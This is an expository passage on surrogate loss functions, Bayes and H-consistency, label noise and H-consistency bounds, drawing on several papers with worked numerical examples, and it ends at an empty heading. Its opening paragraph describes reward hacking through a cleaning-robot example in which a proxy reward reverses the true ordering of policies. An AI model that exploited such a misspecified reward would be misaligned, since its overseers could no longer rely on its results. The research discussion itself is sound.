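In reinforcement learning, too, two objectives can share an optimum without ordering all the alternatives the same way. A reward function assigns numbers to what an agent does, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a change to the rewards called potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. It adds a bonus for reaching a state and subtracts a matching amount on leaving it, so the total changes by an amount that depends only on the starting state, and the order of all policies stays the same. Many other changes preserve only the optimum. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which ones do so, and notes that preserving the whole order may be prudent because learning algorithms often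 fail to find the optimal policy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cleaning robot. The true rewards for cleaning an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 3, but the robot's reward function gives 1 for each. Cleaning all three rooms is the best policy under both. But cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning only the kitchen under the robot's rewards, by 2 to 1, and lower under the true rewards, by 2.5 to 3. The paper also proves that if policies may choose actions at random, and every such policy is available, two reward functions can avoid all such reversals only if they order every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

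## What happens when the model class is restricted?

The proof of Bayes consistency assumes that the learner can give each input its own best score. A linear classifier can't do this, because changing one weight changes the score at almost every input. Minimising a Bayes consistent surrogate over linear classifiers can therefore produce a classifier with a much higher error rate than the best linear one, and an inconsistent surrogate sometimes does better.

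### An example that defeats every convex surrogate

Ben-David and colleagues constructed an example with a single feature x and a classifier of the form f(x) = wx + b. Here is a version with specific numbers:

| Share of examples | x | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.05 | +1 |
| 45% | −0.05 | −1 |
| 5% | 1 | −1 |
| 5% | −1 | +1 |

In 90% of the examples, x is close to zero and has the same sign as the label. In the other 10%, x is far from zero and has the opposite sign. The best linear classifier predicts the sign of x, so it is wrong only on the far examples, and its error rate is 10%.

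Changing b to −b leaves the surrogate risk the same, so for a convex loss b = 0 is at least as good as any other choice. The near examples then have a margin of 0.05w and the far ones a margin of −w, which gives

Rφ(w) = 0.9·φ(0.05w) + 0.1·φ(−w)

The derivative at w = 0 is (0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1)·φ′(0) = −0.055·φ′(0). A convex calibrated loss has φ′(0) < 0, so this derivative is positive. Because the risk is convex, its minimum is therefore at a negative slope. The resulting classifier gets the far examples right and the near ones wrong, so its error rate is 90%.

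| | w = −1 | w = 1 | w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Hinge risk | 0.945 | 1.055 | 2.10 |
| Logistic risk | 0.678 | 0.733 | 2.28 |
| Squared risk | 0.992 | 1.212 | 44.1 |
| Exponential risk | 0.983 | 1.128 | 48.5 million |

A steeper slope doesn't help. At w = 20 the near examples have a margin of 1, but the far ones have a margin of −20.

More generally, suppose a share ν of the examples is far from zero and the rest are at a distance M from it. The same argument works whenever M is below ν/(1 − ν). If the best linear classifier is wrong on 0.1% of examples, M = 0.001 is close enough, and every convex calibrated loss leads to an error rate of 99.9%. Ben-David and colleagues concluded that, for every convex loss and any positive error rate of the best linear classifier, the surrogate's minimiser can have an error rate arbitrarily close to 100%.

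Each input in this example has only one label, so the labels contain no noise. A cubic function of x can label all four points correctly, and minimising the hinge, logistic or exponential loss over cubics would produce one. The failure comes from using these losses with straight lines.

### Guarantees when there is a margin

In the example, most of the data is very close to the decision boundary. Ben-David and colleagues also considered the case where most of the data is farther from a good linear classifier's boundary. Suppose inputs have length at most 1, and some linear classifier with a weight vector of length at most B gives all but a fraction ν of the examples a margin of at least 1. The examples with that margin are then at least M = 1/B from the boundary.

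For the hinge loss, the minimiser's error rate is at most (B + 1)ν. Examples with a margin of at least 1 have zero hinge loss, and the loss on the others is at most B + 1 when scores stay between −B and B. The good classifier's hinge risk is therefore at most (B + 1)ν, and the minimiser's is no higher. The minimiser's error rate can't exceed its hinge risk, because the hinge loss is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss.

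No convex loss has a guarantee better than half of this. For every one of them, the worst-case error rate is at least (B + 1)ν/2, or ½ if that is smaller. A variation on the earlier example shows how the hinge loss can come close to this figure. Let M = 0.05, so that B = 20, and suppose that

- 1% of examples are at x = −1 and have the label +1
- 10% are at x = −0.05 and have the label −1
- 89% are at x = 0.05 and have the label +1

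A boundary at zero gives an error rate of 1%. Giving the near examples a margin of 1 requires a slope of 20, and the far examples then have a hinge loss of 21, so the risk is 0.21. A constant score of 1 has a hinge loss of 2 on the 10% of examples with negative labels and zero on the rest, so its risk is 0.20. No other line has a lower risk. Minimising the hinge loss therefore gives a classifier that always predicts +1 and is wrong 10% of the time. The general upper bound here is 21%.

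Other losses can have a much higher worst-case error rate than the hinge loss. With a margin of 0.1 and ν equal to one in 100,000, minimizing the hinge loss guarantees an error rate of at most 0.011%, but the worst case for the exponential loss is at least 1.7%. The squared hinge loss also has a worse guarantee when the margin is small, because its worst-case error grows with B² instead of B. Ben-David and colleagues' lower bounds for the logistic and hinge losses both grow in proportion to B.

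In the bounds for unrestricted functions, the logistic loss had a square-root rate because of its curvature at a margin of zero. When the model class is restricted, the important property is how fast a loss grows as the margin becomes more negative. The logistic loss is almost linear for large negative margins, so badly misclassified examples influence the fit about as much as under the hinge loss. Under the exponential loss, a few such examples can outweigh all the others.

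Ben-David and colleagues argue that the hinge loss keeps its advantage over the squared loss when the learner has only a finite sample, at least if there are many features. They also cite an algorithm with a slightly better guarantee. Its error rate is lower by a factor of about log(1/M), but it may return a nonlinear classifier.

### Trading inputs and thresholds against each other

A limited class forces the learner to accept a worse score at one input in return for a better score at another. In the first example, raising the slope by 1 adds 0.05 to the margin of each near example and subtracts 1 from the margin of each far one. The 0-1 loss depends only on how many examples are misclassified, so it favours the near examples, which make up 90% of the data. Near a score of zero, the change in a surrogate loss depends on the share of examples multiplied by the change in margin. This is 0.9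 × 0.05 = 0.045 for the near examples and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for the far ones, so raising the slope increases the surrogate loss. The choice of loss therefore determines how much weight each input gets in the trade-off. An unrestricted learner can choose the score at each input separately, so this weighting doesn't affect its optimum.

A limited class can also force a trade between decision thresholds. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, studied this for proper losses, each of which is a weighted mixture of the costs at every threshold. Suppose three equally common inputs, x = 0, 1 and 2, have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 of a positive label, and the forecast must be a straight line that stays between 0 and 1. Two such lines are:

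| x | True probability | Line with the lowest squared error | Alternative line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

If the prediction is +1 whenever the line is above a threshold of 0.7, the line with the lowest squared error gives the right decision at all three inputs. With a threshold of 0.3, it is wrong at x = 1. The alternative line is right at all three inputs with a threshold of 0.3, but wrong at x = 2 with a threshold of 0.7. No permitted line is right for both thresholds, because it would have to be at most 0.3 at x = 1 and at least 0.7 at x = 2, which would make it negative at x = 0.

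Buja and colleagues state that the lowest mixed loss a single model can reach is at least the mixture of the lowest losses that separate models could reach, one for each threshold. When the class contains the true probabilities, one model is optimal for every threshold. Otherwise, the threshold weights affect which people get good decisions. The log loss puts heavy weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, so a linear model fitted with it may do worse at the threshold someone uses.

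Their remedy is to tailor the loss to that threshold, using weights proportional to c^(α − 1)·(1 − c)^(β − 1). Setting α = β = −½ gives the exponential loss, 0 gives the log loss and 1 gives the squared error. Increasing α and β while holding α/(α + β) at the chosen threshold concentrates the weight around that threshold. They expect this to help most with linear models and least with flexible ones. They think boosting probably succeeds despite the exponential loss, because the functions it fits are flexible enough to make the loss's extreme weights harmless.

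### H-consistency

Long and Servedio (2013) adapted the definition of consistency to a restricted model class H in *Consistency versus Realizable H-Consistency for Multiclass Classification*. A surrogate is H-consistent if, for every distribution and every ε > 0, there is some δ > 0 such that any classifier in H whose surrogate risk is within δ of the lowest in H has an error rate within ε of the lowest in H. When H contains all measurable functions, H-consistency is Bayes consistency.

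Ben-David and colleagues' example shows that no convex loss is H-consistent for linear classifiers, so Long and Servedio also defined a weaker property. Realizable H-consistency requires the H-consistency condition to hold only for distributions that some member of H labels without error.

For two classes and linear functions, the hinge, logistic and exponential losses have this weaker property. If a linear classifier makes no errors, multiplying its weights by a large enough number makes almost all margins large and brings the surrogate risk arbitrarily close to zero. Every wrong prediction has a loss of at least φ(0), so a classifier with surrogate risk near zero has an error rate near zero.

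With more classes, a consistent loss can fail even this test. Long and Servedio tested two losses on artificial data with 10 classes and 100 features. For each class they generated a weight vector, and they gave each input the label of the class with the highest linear score. The data therefore had no noise, and a linear classifier could label all of it correctly. The consistent surrogate was the one-versus-all logistic loss,

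ln(1 + e^(−u_y)) + the sum of ln(1 + e^(u_i)) over the other classes i

where y is the true class. It adds up a separate yes-or-no logistic loss for each class. The other surrogate was the Crammer-Singer loss, which is inconsistent in general.

Linear classifiers trained on 10,000 examples and tested on another 10,000 averaged 87.5% accuracy with the consistent loss and 94.4% with the Crammer-Singer loss over five runs, each with new weight vectors. In one run the gap was much wider, with accuracies of 82.6% and 94.2%.

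Long and Servedio's explanation is that the ten weight vectors all came from a two-dimensional subspace, so many of them were similar. A good linear classifier then has to give high scores to several classes, with the true class scoring only slightly higher than the others. The one-versus-all loss penalises a high score for any wrong class, even if the true class scores higher, while the Crammer-Singer loss penalises it only if the gap between the two scores is too small.

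### An error rate of 20% on separable data

The gap in the experiment could have come partly from the finite sample or the training algorithm. Long and Servedio ruled out both with a construction that uses the exact minimum over the whole distribution. It has eight classes and eight inputs, one per class, spaced 45 degrees apart on the unit circle. Common inputs, with probability 1/5 each, alternate with rare ones, with probability 1/20 each. Every input is labeled correctly if each class's weight vector points at that class's input.

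With the one-versus-all logistic loss, the optimal weight vectors point in these directions, but their lengths are about 2.08 for the common classes and 0.40 for the rare ones. At a rare input, the correct class therefore scores about 0.40, while the common class on either side, 45 degrees away, scores 2.08 × cos 45°, or about 1.47. The classifier is wrong on all four rare inputs, so its error rate is 20%. Long and Servedio proved that this error rate is at least 1/5, and that a similar failure occurs for a family of losses that treat each class's score separately.

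They also proved that the Crammer-Singer loss is realizable H-consistent for any class that is closed under scaling, meaning that any constant multiple of a scoring function in the class is also in the class. The proof is the scaling argument above, applied to the gap between the true class's score and the highest other score instead of the margin. The result covers linear functions and neural networks of a fixed architecture, provided that the final layer doesn't restrict the scores to a bounded range. The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the hinge, so a logistic function of the same gap would also work, because that loss still compares the scores with one another.

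### Repairing the consistent loss by changing the class

Zhang and Agarwal (2020), in *Bayes Consistency vs. H-Consistency*, pointed out that the Crammer-Singer loss is calibrated on realizable data, so calibration doesn't distinguish the two losses in the experiment.

In a linear classifier with several classes, each class wins in a region bounded by several straight edges, one for each neighbouring class. The one-versus-all loss trains a single score for each class, whose sign should separate that class's region from everything else. If the score is linear, its boundary is one straight line, which usually can't match the region's edges.

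Zhang and Agarwal therefore kept the loss and changed the scores. If g_y(x) is the linear score of class y, their new score is

f_y(x) = g_y(x) − (highest g_i(x) among the other classes i)

The new score for class y is positive exactly where class y has the highest linear score, so its boundary matches that of the region where the classifier predicts y. The new scores use the same number of parameters as the linear scores and rank the same class first, so the final classifier is still linear. Zhang and Agarwal proved that minimising the one-versus-all logistic loss over these scores gives an error rate approaching zero on any data that a linear classifier can label perfectly. In an example with two features and four classes, the new scores raised accuracy from 0.886 to 0.986.

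With this repair, the risk is no longer convex in the parameters, and training took two to three times as long as with the Crammer-Singer or ordinary multiclass logistic loss. The new scores improved the accuracy of the one-versus-all hinge loss on each of seven real datasets, where a perfect linear classifier was not guaranteed to exist. On the Sensorless dataset, accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.78. For the one-versus-all logistic loss, the new scores did better on five datasets and worse on two. Zhang and Agarwal don't recommend the method for general use, since the standard multiclass losses gave comparable results faster.

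The ordinary multiclass logistic loss, which compares all the scores with one another, doesn't need this repair. Zhang and Agarwal list it as both Bayes consistent and realizable H-consistent for linear functions. But all of these positive results require realizability, which even a small amount of label noise can remove.

### Label noise

Suppose noise flips each label with probability ρ < ½. If the original probability of a positive label at an input was η, the new one is (1 − 2ρ)η + ρ, which is on the same side of ½ as η, so the most likely label stays the same. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, point out that any calibrated loss is therefore robust to this noise when the learner can choose any function. Minimising the loss on the noisy distribution gives the same predictions as on the clean one, except at inputs where both labels were equally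 likely.

With linear functions, the same noise can greatly reduce accuracy. Long and Servedio proved this in 2008 while studying boosting, which builds a classifier as a weighted sum of simple rules. Experiments had shown that AdaBoost, which minimises the exponential loss in this way, could have poor accuracy on noisy data. *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) restates the theorem for convex losses that are smooth, never increase, slope downwards at zero and approach zero for large margins, which include the logistic and exponential losses. For any such loss and any noise rate between 0 and ½, there is a distribution on three points that a linear classifier can separate with a margin, but the linear classifier that minimises the surrogate risk under noise misclassifies half of the clean data.

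The three points all have the label +1, and the classifier has two weights and no intercept, so its score is a·x₁ + b·x₂. The table gives the result for the logistic loss with 10% label noise:

| Share | Input (x₁, x₂) | Score at the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | (1, 0) | 2.92 |
| 25% | (0.05, 0.25) | 1.03 |
| 50% | (0.05, −0.05) | −0.03 |

The optimal weights are a ≈ 2.92 and b ≈ 3.54, and the classifier is wrong at the last input, which accounts for half the data. Without noise, increasing a would raise all three scores and reduce the risk towards zero. With noise, 10% of the labels at the first input are negative, so the expected loss there starts to rise once the score passes ln 9, or about 2.2. This keeps a small. The scores of the other two inputs depend mainly on b, and raising b by 1 adds 0.25 to the second input's score but subtracts only 0.05 from the last input's. The last input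 is twice as probable as the second, but that isn't enough to offset a score change five times smaller.

An unrestricted learner would give all three inputs a score of 2.2, which is optimal at each. A linear classifier with an intercept would do the same. Van Rooyen and colleagues in effect make this point when they say that an intercept gives the example a trivial solution.

### The unhinged loss

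One response to the theorem is to look for another convex loss. Van Rooyen and colleagues proposed the unhinged loss, φ(m) = 1 − m, which is the hinge loss without its cut-off at zero. Flipping a label changes the sign of the margin, so the expected loss under noise is

(1 − ρ)(1 − m) + ρ(1 + m) = 1 − (1 − 2ρ)m

This is a positive multiple of the clean loss plus a constant. The noisy and clean risks therefore order all functions the same way and have the same minimisers in every class. The scores have to be bounded, since the loss falls without limit as margins grow. A surrogate and its target usually lack this strict agreement, which here holds between the noisy and clean versions of one loss. Van Rooyen and colleagues proved that the unhinged loss is the only convex loss with this property, up to scaling and added constants.

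On random samples of 800 examples from Long and Servedio's construction, with 40% of the labels flipped, the average error rate over 125 trials was 42% for the hinge loss and zero for the unhinged loss. The unhinged loss didn't always do better on real data. On one dataset without added noise, its error rate was 19%, compared with 5% for the hinge loss.

They also showed that a heavy penalty on the squared length of the weight vector makes other losses behave the same way. The penalty keeps all scores close to zero, where any smooth loss is nearly a straight line, so the solution approaches the one for the unhinged loss. With the hinge loss, the two solutions coincide once the penalty is large enough. The noise robustness of a loss therefore depends partly on the strength of the penalty.

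Robustness means only that noise doesn't make the classifier worse. In their 2021 note, Long and Servedio gave a clean, separable distribution on which the unhinged loss fails. Again all labels are +1. A quarter of the data is at (1, 0), a quarter is at about (0.05, 1), and half is at (0.05, −0.1). When all labels are positive, the unhinged loss's optimal weight vector points in the direction of the average input, which here is about (0.29, 0.20). With those weights, the score of the last input is 0.29 × 0.05 − 0.20 × 0.1, or about −0.006, so the classifier is wrong on half the data with or without noise. The unhinged loss is calibrated for bounded scores, convex and robust to noise, yet it isn't realizable H-consistent for linear functions with bounded weights.

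The squared loss has a similar problem. Van Rooyen and colleagues credit Manwani and Sastry with proving that it too is robust to label noise with linear functions. But on the three points in the table above, the optimal weights are about 1.13 and 2.10, which give the last input a score of about −0.05. The error rate is therefore 50% even on the clean labels. The scaling argument doesn't apply here, because the squared loss penalises margins above 1. Adding an intercept would remove the errors in this example, but not if each point also has a mirror image on the other side of the origin with the label −1. The best intercept is then zero, and the classifier is again wrong on half the data. This contradicts a remark by Ben-David and colleagues, who allow an intercept and say that minimising any calibrated convex loss gives no errors on linearly separable data.

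Researchers are still looking for losses that combine robustness with accuracy. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) addresses this problem for networks trained on noisy labels.

### Whether the class is at fault

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, argue that the linear class is responsible for the failure in Long and Servedio's noise theorem. Most papers that cite the theorem attribute the failure to convex losses or to boosting. Mansour, Nock and Williamson designed a boosting algorithm that works with several kinds of model and trained it on noisy versions of Long and Servedio's data. With linear classifiers, accuracy on the clean labels fell to 50% when the points' margin was small enough. With decision trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers, the same algorithm and losses reached the optimal prediction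 at every noise level tested.

The experiment shows that convexity alone doesn't cause the failure. It is weaker evidence for trees in general, because every clean label in the example is +1. A tree can start with a constant prediction, and the right constant solves the problem, as an intercept does for a linear classifier.

Blaming the class alone would also be a mistake, and Mansour and colleagues warn against it. The 0-1 loss would have no difficulty with linear classifiers here. If a classifier's clean error rate is e, its error rate on noisy labels is ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e, so the classifier with the fewest errors is the same in both cases. Changing the loss, the class or the distribution can each remove the failure. For the three points in the table, the error rates on clean labels are:

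| Loss | Class | Trained on clean labels | Trained with 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Linear, no intercept | 0% | 50% |
| Logistic | Linear, with intercept | 0% | 0% |
| Logistic | Decision tree | 0% | 0% |
| Squared | Linear, no intercept | 50% | 50% |
| Unhinged, bounded weights | Linear, no intercept | 0% | 0% |
| 0-1 | Linear, no intercept | 0% | 0% |

Mansour and colleagues connect this to two meanings of "loss". In the decision theory that Abraham Wald developed in the mid-twentieth century, the loss is part of the problem because it expresses what someone wants to achieve, whereas in much of machine learning it is part of the method. They write that, on Wald's view, all the work inspired by Long and Servedio's theorem is a perhaps unsurprising side effect of trying to solve one problem with a loss meant for another.

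Bayes consistency depends only on the loss. When the model class is restricted, whether minimising the surrogate also minimises the error rate depends on the loss, the class and the distribution together. Someone who claims that logistic regression and the error rate have the same optimum therefore has to specify which functions the model can represent and how the data are distributed.

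## What do H-consistency bounds add?

Bayes consistency doesn't take the model class into account, and no convex loss is H-consistent for linear functions. In 2022, Awasthi, Mao, Mohri and Zhong proposed another kind of guarantee, the H-consistency bound. It limits how far a function's error rate can exceed the best in its class H, given how far its surrogate risk exceeds the best in H. One of their papers covers binary classification and another covers multiclass, and Zhong's 2025 thesis collects these results with later ones. The bounds hold even where H-consistency fails, because they include a correction for the class's limitations. This correction can be so large that the bound allows almost any error rate.

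### The inequality and its proof

Call the amount by which a function's risk exceeds the lowest risk in H its shortfall. As Mao and colleagues state it, an H-consistency bound has the form

R(f) − R*(H) + M ≤ Γ(Rφ(f) − Rφ*(H) + Mφ)

for every f in H and every distribution. The left side is the target shortfall plus a term M, and the expression inside Γ (gamma) is the surrogate shortfall plus a term Mφ. Γ is a concave function that never decreases. It does the same job as the calibration function ψ, but in the opposite direction, turning a surrogate quantity into a cap on a target quantity.

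M and Mφ are the minimizability gaps for the two losses. Each gap is the lowest risk that a single member of H can reach, minus the average over all inputs of the lowest expected loss that any member of H can reach at that input. The best member can differ from input to input, and no single member can do better than the best one at each input, so a gap is never negative.

The proof again works one input at a time.

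1. Define the conditional regret of f at an input as its expected loss there minus the lowest expected loss any member of H can reach there.
2. Show that, at every input, the target regret is at most Γ of the surrogate regret. This is the only step that depends on the particular loss.
3. Average over inputs. Because Γ is concave, Jensen's inequality implies that the average of Γ is at most Γ of the average.
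4. Rewrite the averages. The average regret is R(f) minus the average of the pointwise minima, which by the definition of the gap equals R(f) − R*(H) + M. The same holds for the surrogate.

When H contains all measurable functions, both gaps are zero, so they didn't appear in the proof for Bayes consistency.

Mao and colleagues argue that any bound of this kind needs the gaps. Ben-David and colleagues' worst cases show why for linear functions. Without the gaps, a bound would have to allow a target shortfall of almost 1 even when the surrogate shortfall is zero, so it would rule out nothing.

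### Explicit bounds for linear functions

Zhong's thesis derives Γ for linear functions w·x + b, where ‖x‖ ≤ 1, ‖w‖ ≤ W and |b| ≤ B. At an input x, the score can take any value between −(W‖x‖ + B) and W‖x‖ + B. This range is narrowest at x = 0, where only the intercept matters. The bound must hold even for distributions concentrated at that point, so Γ depends on B and not on W.

Consider the hinge loss at x = 0 with η = (1 + θ)/2. As before, the best wrong-sign score is zero, with an expected loss of 1. The best available score is now B, or 1 if B is larger, with a loss of 1 − θ·min(B, 1). A mistake that adds θ to the error therefore adds at least θ·min(B, 1) to the surrogate risk, and

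R(f) − R*(H) + M ≤ (Rφ(f) − Rφ*(H) + Mφ) / min(B, 1)

The surrogate gap in this bound is

Mφ = Rφ*(H) − the average of 1 − |2η(x) − 1|·min(W‖x‖ + B, 1)

so W affects the guarantee only through the gap, while B affects both the gap and Γ.

For the logistic loss, the best unrestricted score is the log-odds, ln((1 + θ)/(1 − θ)). If this is no larger than B, the smallest surrogate cost of a mistake is the same as for unrestricted functions. Otherwise the best available score at x = 0 is B, and the cost is

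ln 2 − ½(1 + θ)·ln(1 + e^(−B)) − ½(1 − θ)·ln(1 + e^B)

This is a straight line in θ with slope B/2. (Zhong uses base-2 logarithms, which divide these values by ln 2.) Inverting the two formulas gives the following caps on the left side of the inequality when the surrogate shortfall and gap add up to 0.02:

| Largest intercept B | Hinge | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
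| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.43 |

As B approaches zero, the guarantee disappears for both losses. Zhong gives matching results for neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. In these results, ΛB replaces B, where Λ limits the total size of the output weights and B limits the biases.

### Limits on scores and limits on shape

Because the proof treats each input separately, Γ depends only on which scores the class can produce at a single input. If the class also restricts how scores at different inputs relate, as linear functions do, the effects of that restriction appear only in the gap.

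The bounds are most useful when only the size of the scores is limited. Suppose each input determines its label, and H contains all functions with scores between −0.5 and 0.5. The best function in H scores 0.5 on every positive input and −0.5 on every negative one. It makes no errors, but its hinge risk is 0.5, while an unrestricted function could reach zero. Bartlett and colleagues' theorem therefore guarantees only that its error rate is at most 50%. The H-consistency bound uses the difference between its hinge risk and the lowest hinge risk in H. That difference is zero and so is the minimizability gap, so the bound correctly gives an error rate of zero.

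Many classes don't limit the scores at all. Mao and colleagues call a class complete if it can produce any score at any given input, as linear functions with an unbounded intercept can. For a complete class, the lowest expected loss at each input is the same as for unrestricted functions. The best-in-class terms then cancel, and the inequality becomes

R(f) − R* ≤ Γ(Rφ(f) − Rφ*)

which is Bartlett and colleagues' bound. For ordinary logistic regression, then, the newer inequality contains the same information as the older one, arranged to display the best risks in H.

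Mao and colleagues say that H-consistency bounds are in general tighter than the older ones. Their comparison uses the same Γ for both, but limiting the scores can make Γ worse. For example, suppose we use the hinge loss with B = 0.1 and W = 10, and every input has a length of at least 0.1. Scores of 1 and −1 are then available at every input, so the limits do not raise the lowest expected loss anywhere. The older theorem caps the excess error at the excess hinge risk. The H-consistency bound for bounded linear functions divides that excess risk by 0.1, which makes it ten times looser, because its Γ must also cover inputs at zero, which this distribution does not have.

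### A perfectly minimised surrogate

If training reaches the lowest surrogate risk in H, the surrogate shortfall is zero and the inequality becomes

R(f) − R*(H) ≤ Γ(Mφ) − M

The right side need not be zero. Ben-David and colleagues' example, with 90% of the data near zero and 10% far away with the opposite sign, shows how large it can be. For the squared loss and a line with slope w and intercept b, the risk on that data is

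1 + 0.11w + 0.10225w² + b²

The expected surrogate loss is lowest at b = 0 and w ≈ −0.54, where it is about 0.970. Each input has only one label, and some line fits that label exactly, so the lowest expected loss at each input is zero. The surrogate gap is the difference, about 0.970. The best line has an error rate of 10%, and for each input some line predicts the right label, so the target gap is 0.10.

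For the squared loss, Γ is the square root, so the bound allows a target shortfall of up to √0.970 − 0.10, or about 0.885, which corresponds to an error rate of 98.5%. The actual error rate is 90%, so the bound holds even though minimizing the surrogate selects a classifier that is wrong nine times as often as the best one.

Other losses give similar results:

| Loss | Surrogate gap | Highest error rate the bound allows | Actual error rate |
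|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 0.945 | 94.5% | 90% |
| Squared | 0.970 | 98.5% | 90% |
| Logistic | 0.678 | 99.6% | 90% |
| Exponential | 0.982 | 99.98% | 90% |

With a gap this close to 1, the hinge loss's linear rate hardly helps.

The bound can't identify the better classifier either. Every line with a positive slope has a squared risk above 1, so the bound allows an error rate of 100% for all of them, even though the best one's error rate is 10%. The line with slope −0.54 gets a slightly stronger guarantee but has a far higher error rate than that best line.

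A simulation in Zhong's thesis uses data of the same shape. Seven eighths of the examples are near zero, with labels that match the sign of x, and the rest are at 1 and −1, with labels that oppose it. The function f(x) = −5x is wrong on 87.5% of the examples. As the examples near zero move closer to it, the function's truncated quadratic, logistic and exponential risks each approach a value between 0.875 and 0.877. Zhong correctly presents this as evidence that the bounds are tight, but the function that makes them tight is a bad classifier, since f(x) = x is wrong on only 12.5% of the same data.

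### When the gaps vanish

Mao and colleagues found that when some member of H attains the lowest risk, the gap is zero if and only if a single member reaches the lowest available expected loss at almost every input. More generally, the gap is at most ε if one member comes within ε of those losses on average.

For a complete class, this means that H can match the surrogate loss of the best unrestricted function. Cubics can do this in the example above, so replacing lines with cubics reduces the squared loss's gap from 0.970 to zero, and minimising that loss then gives no errors. With noisy labels, a zero gap for the logistic loss requires H to contain the true log-odds function.

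If the surrogate gap is zero, the target gap is zero too, because both terms on the left of the inequality are nonnegative and Γ(0) = 0. In a complete class, the best error rate in H then equals the Bayes risk. So a zero surrogate gap lets the bound guarantee the best classifier in H only when restricting the class to H does not lower the best achievable accuracy. If the best linear classifier is worse than the Bayes classifier, the surrogate gap is positive for every loss with such a bound.

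Mao and colleagues also say that the gaps are zero in realizable cases, which they consider especially relevant to complex neural networks. Whether this is true depends on the surrogate. The earlier three-point example, with linear functions and no intercept, gives these values:

| Loss and labels | Surrogate gap | Target gap | Shortfall the bound allows | Actual shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
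| Logistic, clean labels | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared, clean labels | 0.60 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Logistic, 10% noise | 0.22 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.40 |

On clean labels, scaling up the weights shrinks the logistic loss's gap to zero, but the squared loss's gap stays positive even though the data are realizable. With label noise, the logistic loss's gap is positive too, because no linear function without an intercept can give all three inputs their best scores.

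Bounding the weights can also create a gap on separable data. The score at an input is then largest when the weight vector points in the input's direction, and one vector can't do this for inputs that lie in different directions. *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025), which extends the bounds to target losses for imbalanced classes, gives a safer condition: the gap is zero when the best risk in H equals the best risk over all measurable functions for the same loss.

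### How the bounds differ from H-consistency

An H-consistency bound doesn't imply H-consistency. The logistic loss has such a bound for linear functions but isn't H-consistent for them. As the surrogate shortfall goes to zero, the bound guarantees that the target shortfall does too only if Γ(Mφ) − M is zero.

The literature often blurs this distinction. Zhong's thesis first defines an H-consistency bound without gaps, as a function of the surrogate shortfall alone. Such a bound implies H-consistency if the function is continuous and equals zero at zero. The explicit bounds for linear functions and networks contain gaps, so this implication doesn't apply to them, but Zhong still describes the thesis's guarantees as significantly stronger than H-consistency. Pu and colleagues group the bounds with Long and Servedio's earlier work as non-asymptotic guarantees for specific classes, and conclude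 that the framework establishes convergence from the surrogate to the target metric. But Long and Servedio's property is asymptotic, and the newer bounds give convergence only under conditions on the gaps.

Mao and colleagues write in their 2024 paper on growth rates that reducing the surrogate shortfall to zero does not, in general, guarantee that the target shortfall also reaches zero. They cite Ben-David and colleagues for the linear case.

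The bounds have three main claimed advantages, and each needs some qualification. First, they are non-asymptotic, so they apply to a function that only approximately minimises the surrogate, but this was already true of Bartlett and colleagues' inequality. Second, they are specific to the hypothesis class, although for a complete class that specificity lies entirely in the gaps. Third, they can be used to compare losses, but comparing Γ alone is not enough because the gap also depends on the loss.

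Neither Γ nor the gap involves a finite sample. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, obtain a finite-sample guarantee by adding a standard bound on the surrogate shortfall. With probability at least 1 − δ, the function that minimises the average surrogate loss on m examples has a target shortfall of at most

Γ(Mφ + 4·(complexity of H) + 2L·√(ln(2/δ)/(2m))) − M

Here L is the largest possible loss, and the complexity term (Rademacher complexity) measures how well the losses of functions in H can match random signs. Suppose the logistic loss never exceeds 5, m is 100,000 and δ is 0.05. The last term inside Γ is then about 0.043, which alone allows a shortfall of about 29%. More data reduces this term and usually the complexity term, but not the gaps.

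### Multiclass losses and cross-entropy

With several classes, the results largely follow those for Bayes consistency, as expected, because a bound that holds for all measurable functions has no gap terms and so implies Bayes consistency. Zhong's thesis reports that the Crammer-Singer construction has no useful bound in general when built from a convex loss such as the hinge, but has one on realizable data. The Weston-Watkins construction has no useful bound with the hinge loss, but has one with the exponential or squared hinge loss. The Lee-Lin-Wahba construction has a useful bound with all three losses.

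The adversarial results are also mostly negative for convex losses. For linear functions and one-hidden-layer networks, any gap-free bound for these losses must allow a target shortfall of at least ½, however small the surrogate shortfall is. A clipped, non-convex version of the hinge loss has a useful bound when gaps are included.

The 2023 paper gave the first H-consistency bounds for cross-entropy, the multiclass logistic loss. It covers a whole family of losses. If p is the probability that the model assigns to the true class, the loss is

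(1 − p^(τ − 1)) / (τ − 1)

with −ln p at τ = 1. (This τ is unrelated to the width of a linear core or the threshold for abstaining.) Setting τ = 0 gives the sum-exponential loss, 1/p − 1, and τ = 2 gives the mean absolute error, 1 − p. Values between 1 and 2 give generalised cross-entropy.

For complete hypothesis classes that treat all labels alike, the paper proves that Γ(t) is at most √(2t) for cross-entropy, regardless of the number of labels n. For generalised cross-entropy, the upper bound is √(2n^(τ − 1)·t), which grows with n. For mean absolute error, it is n·t, which is linear in t but can be very large when n is.

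### Experiments comparing losses

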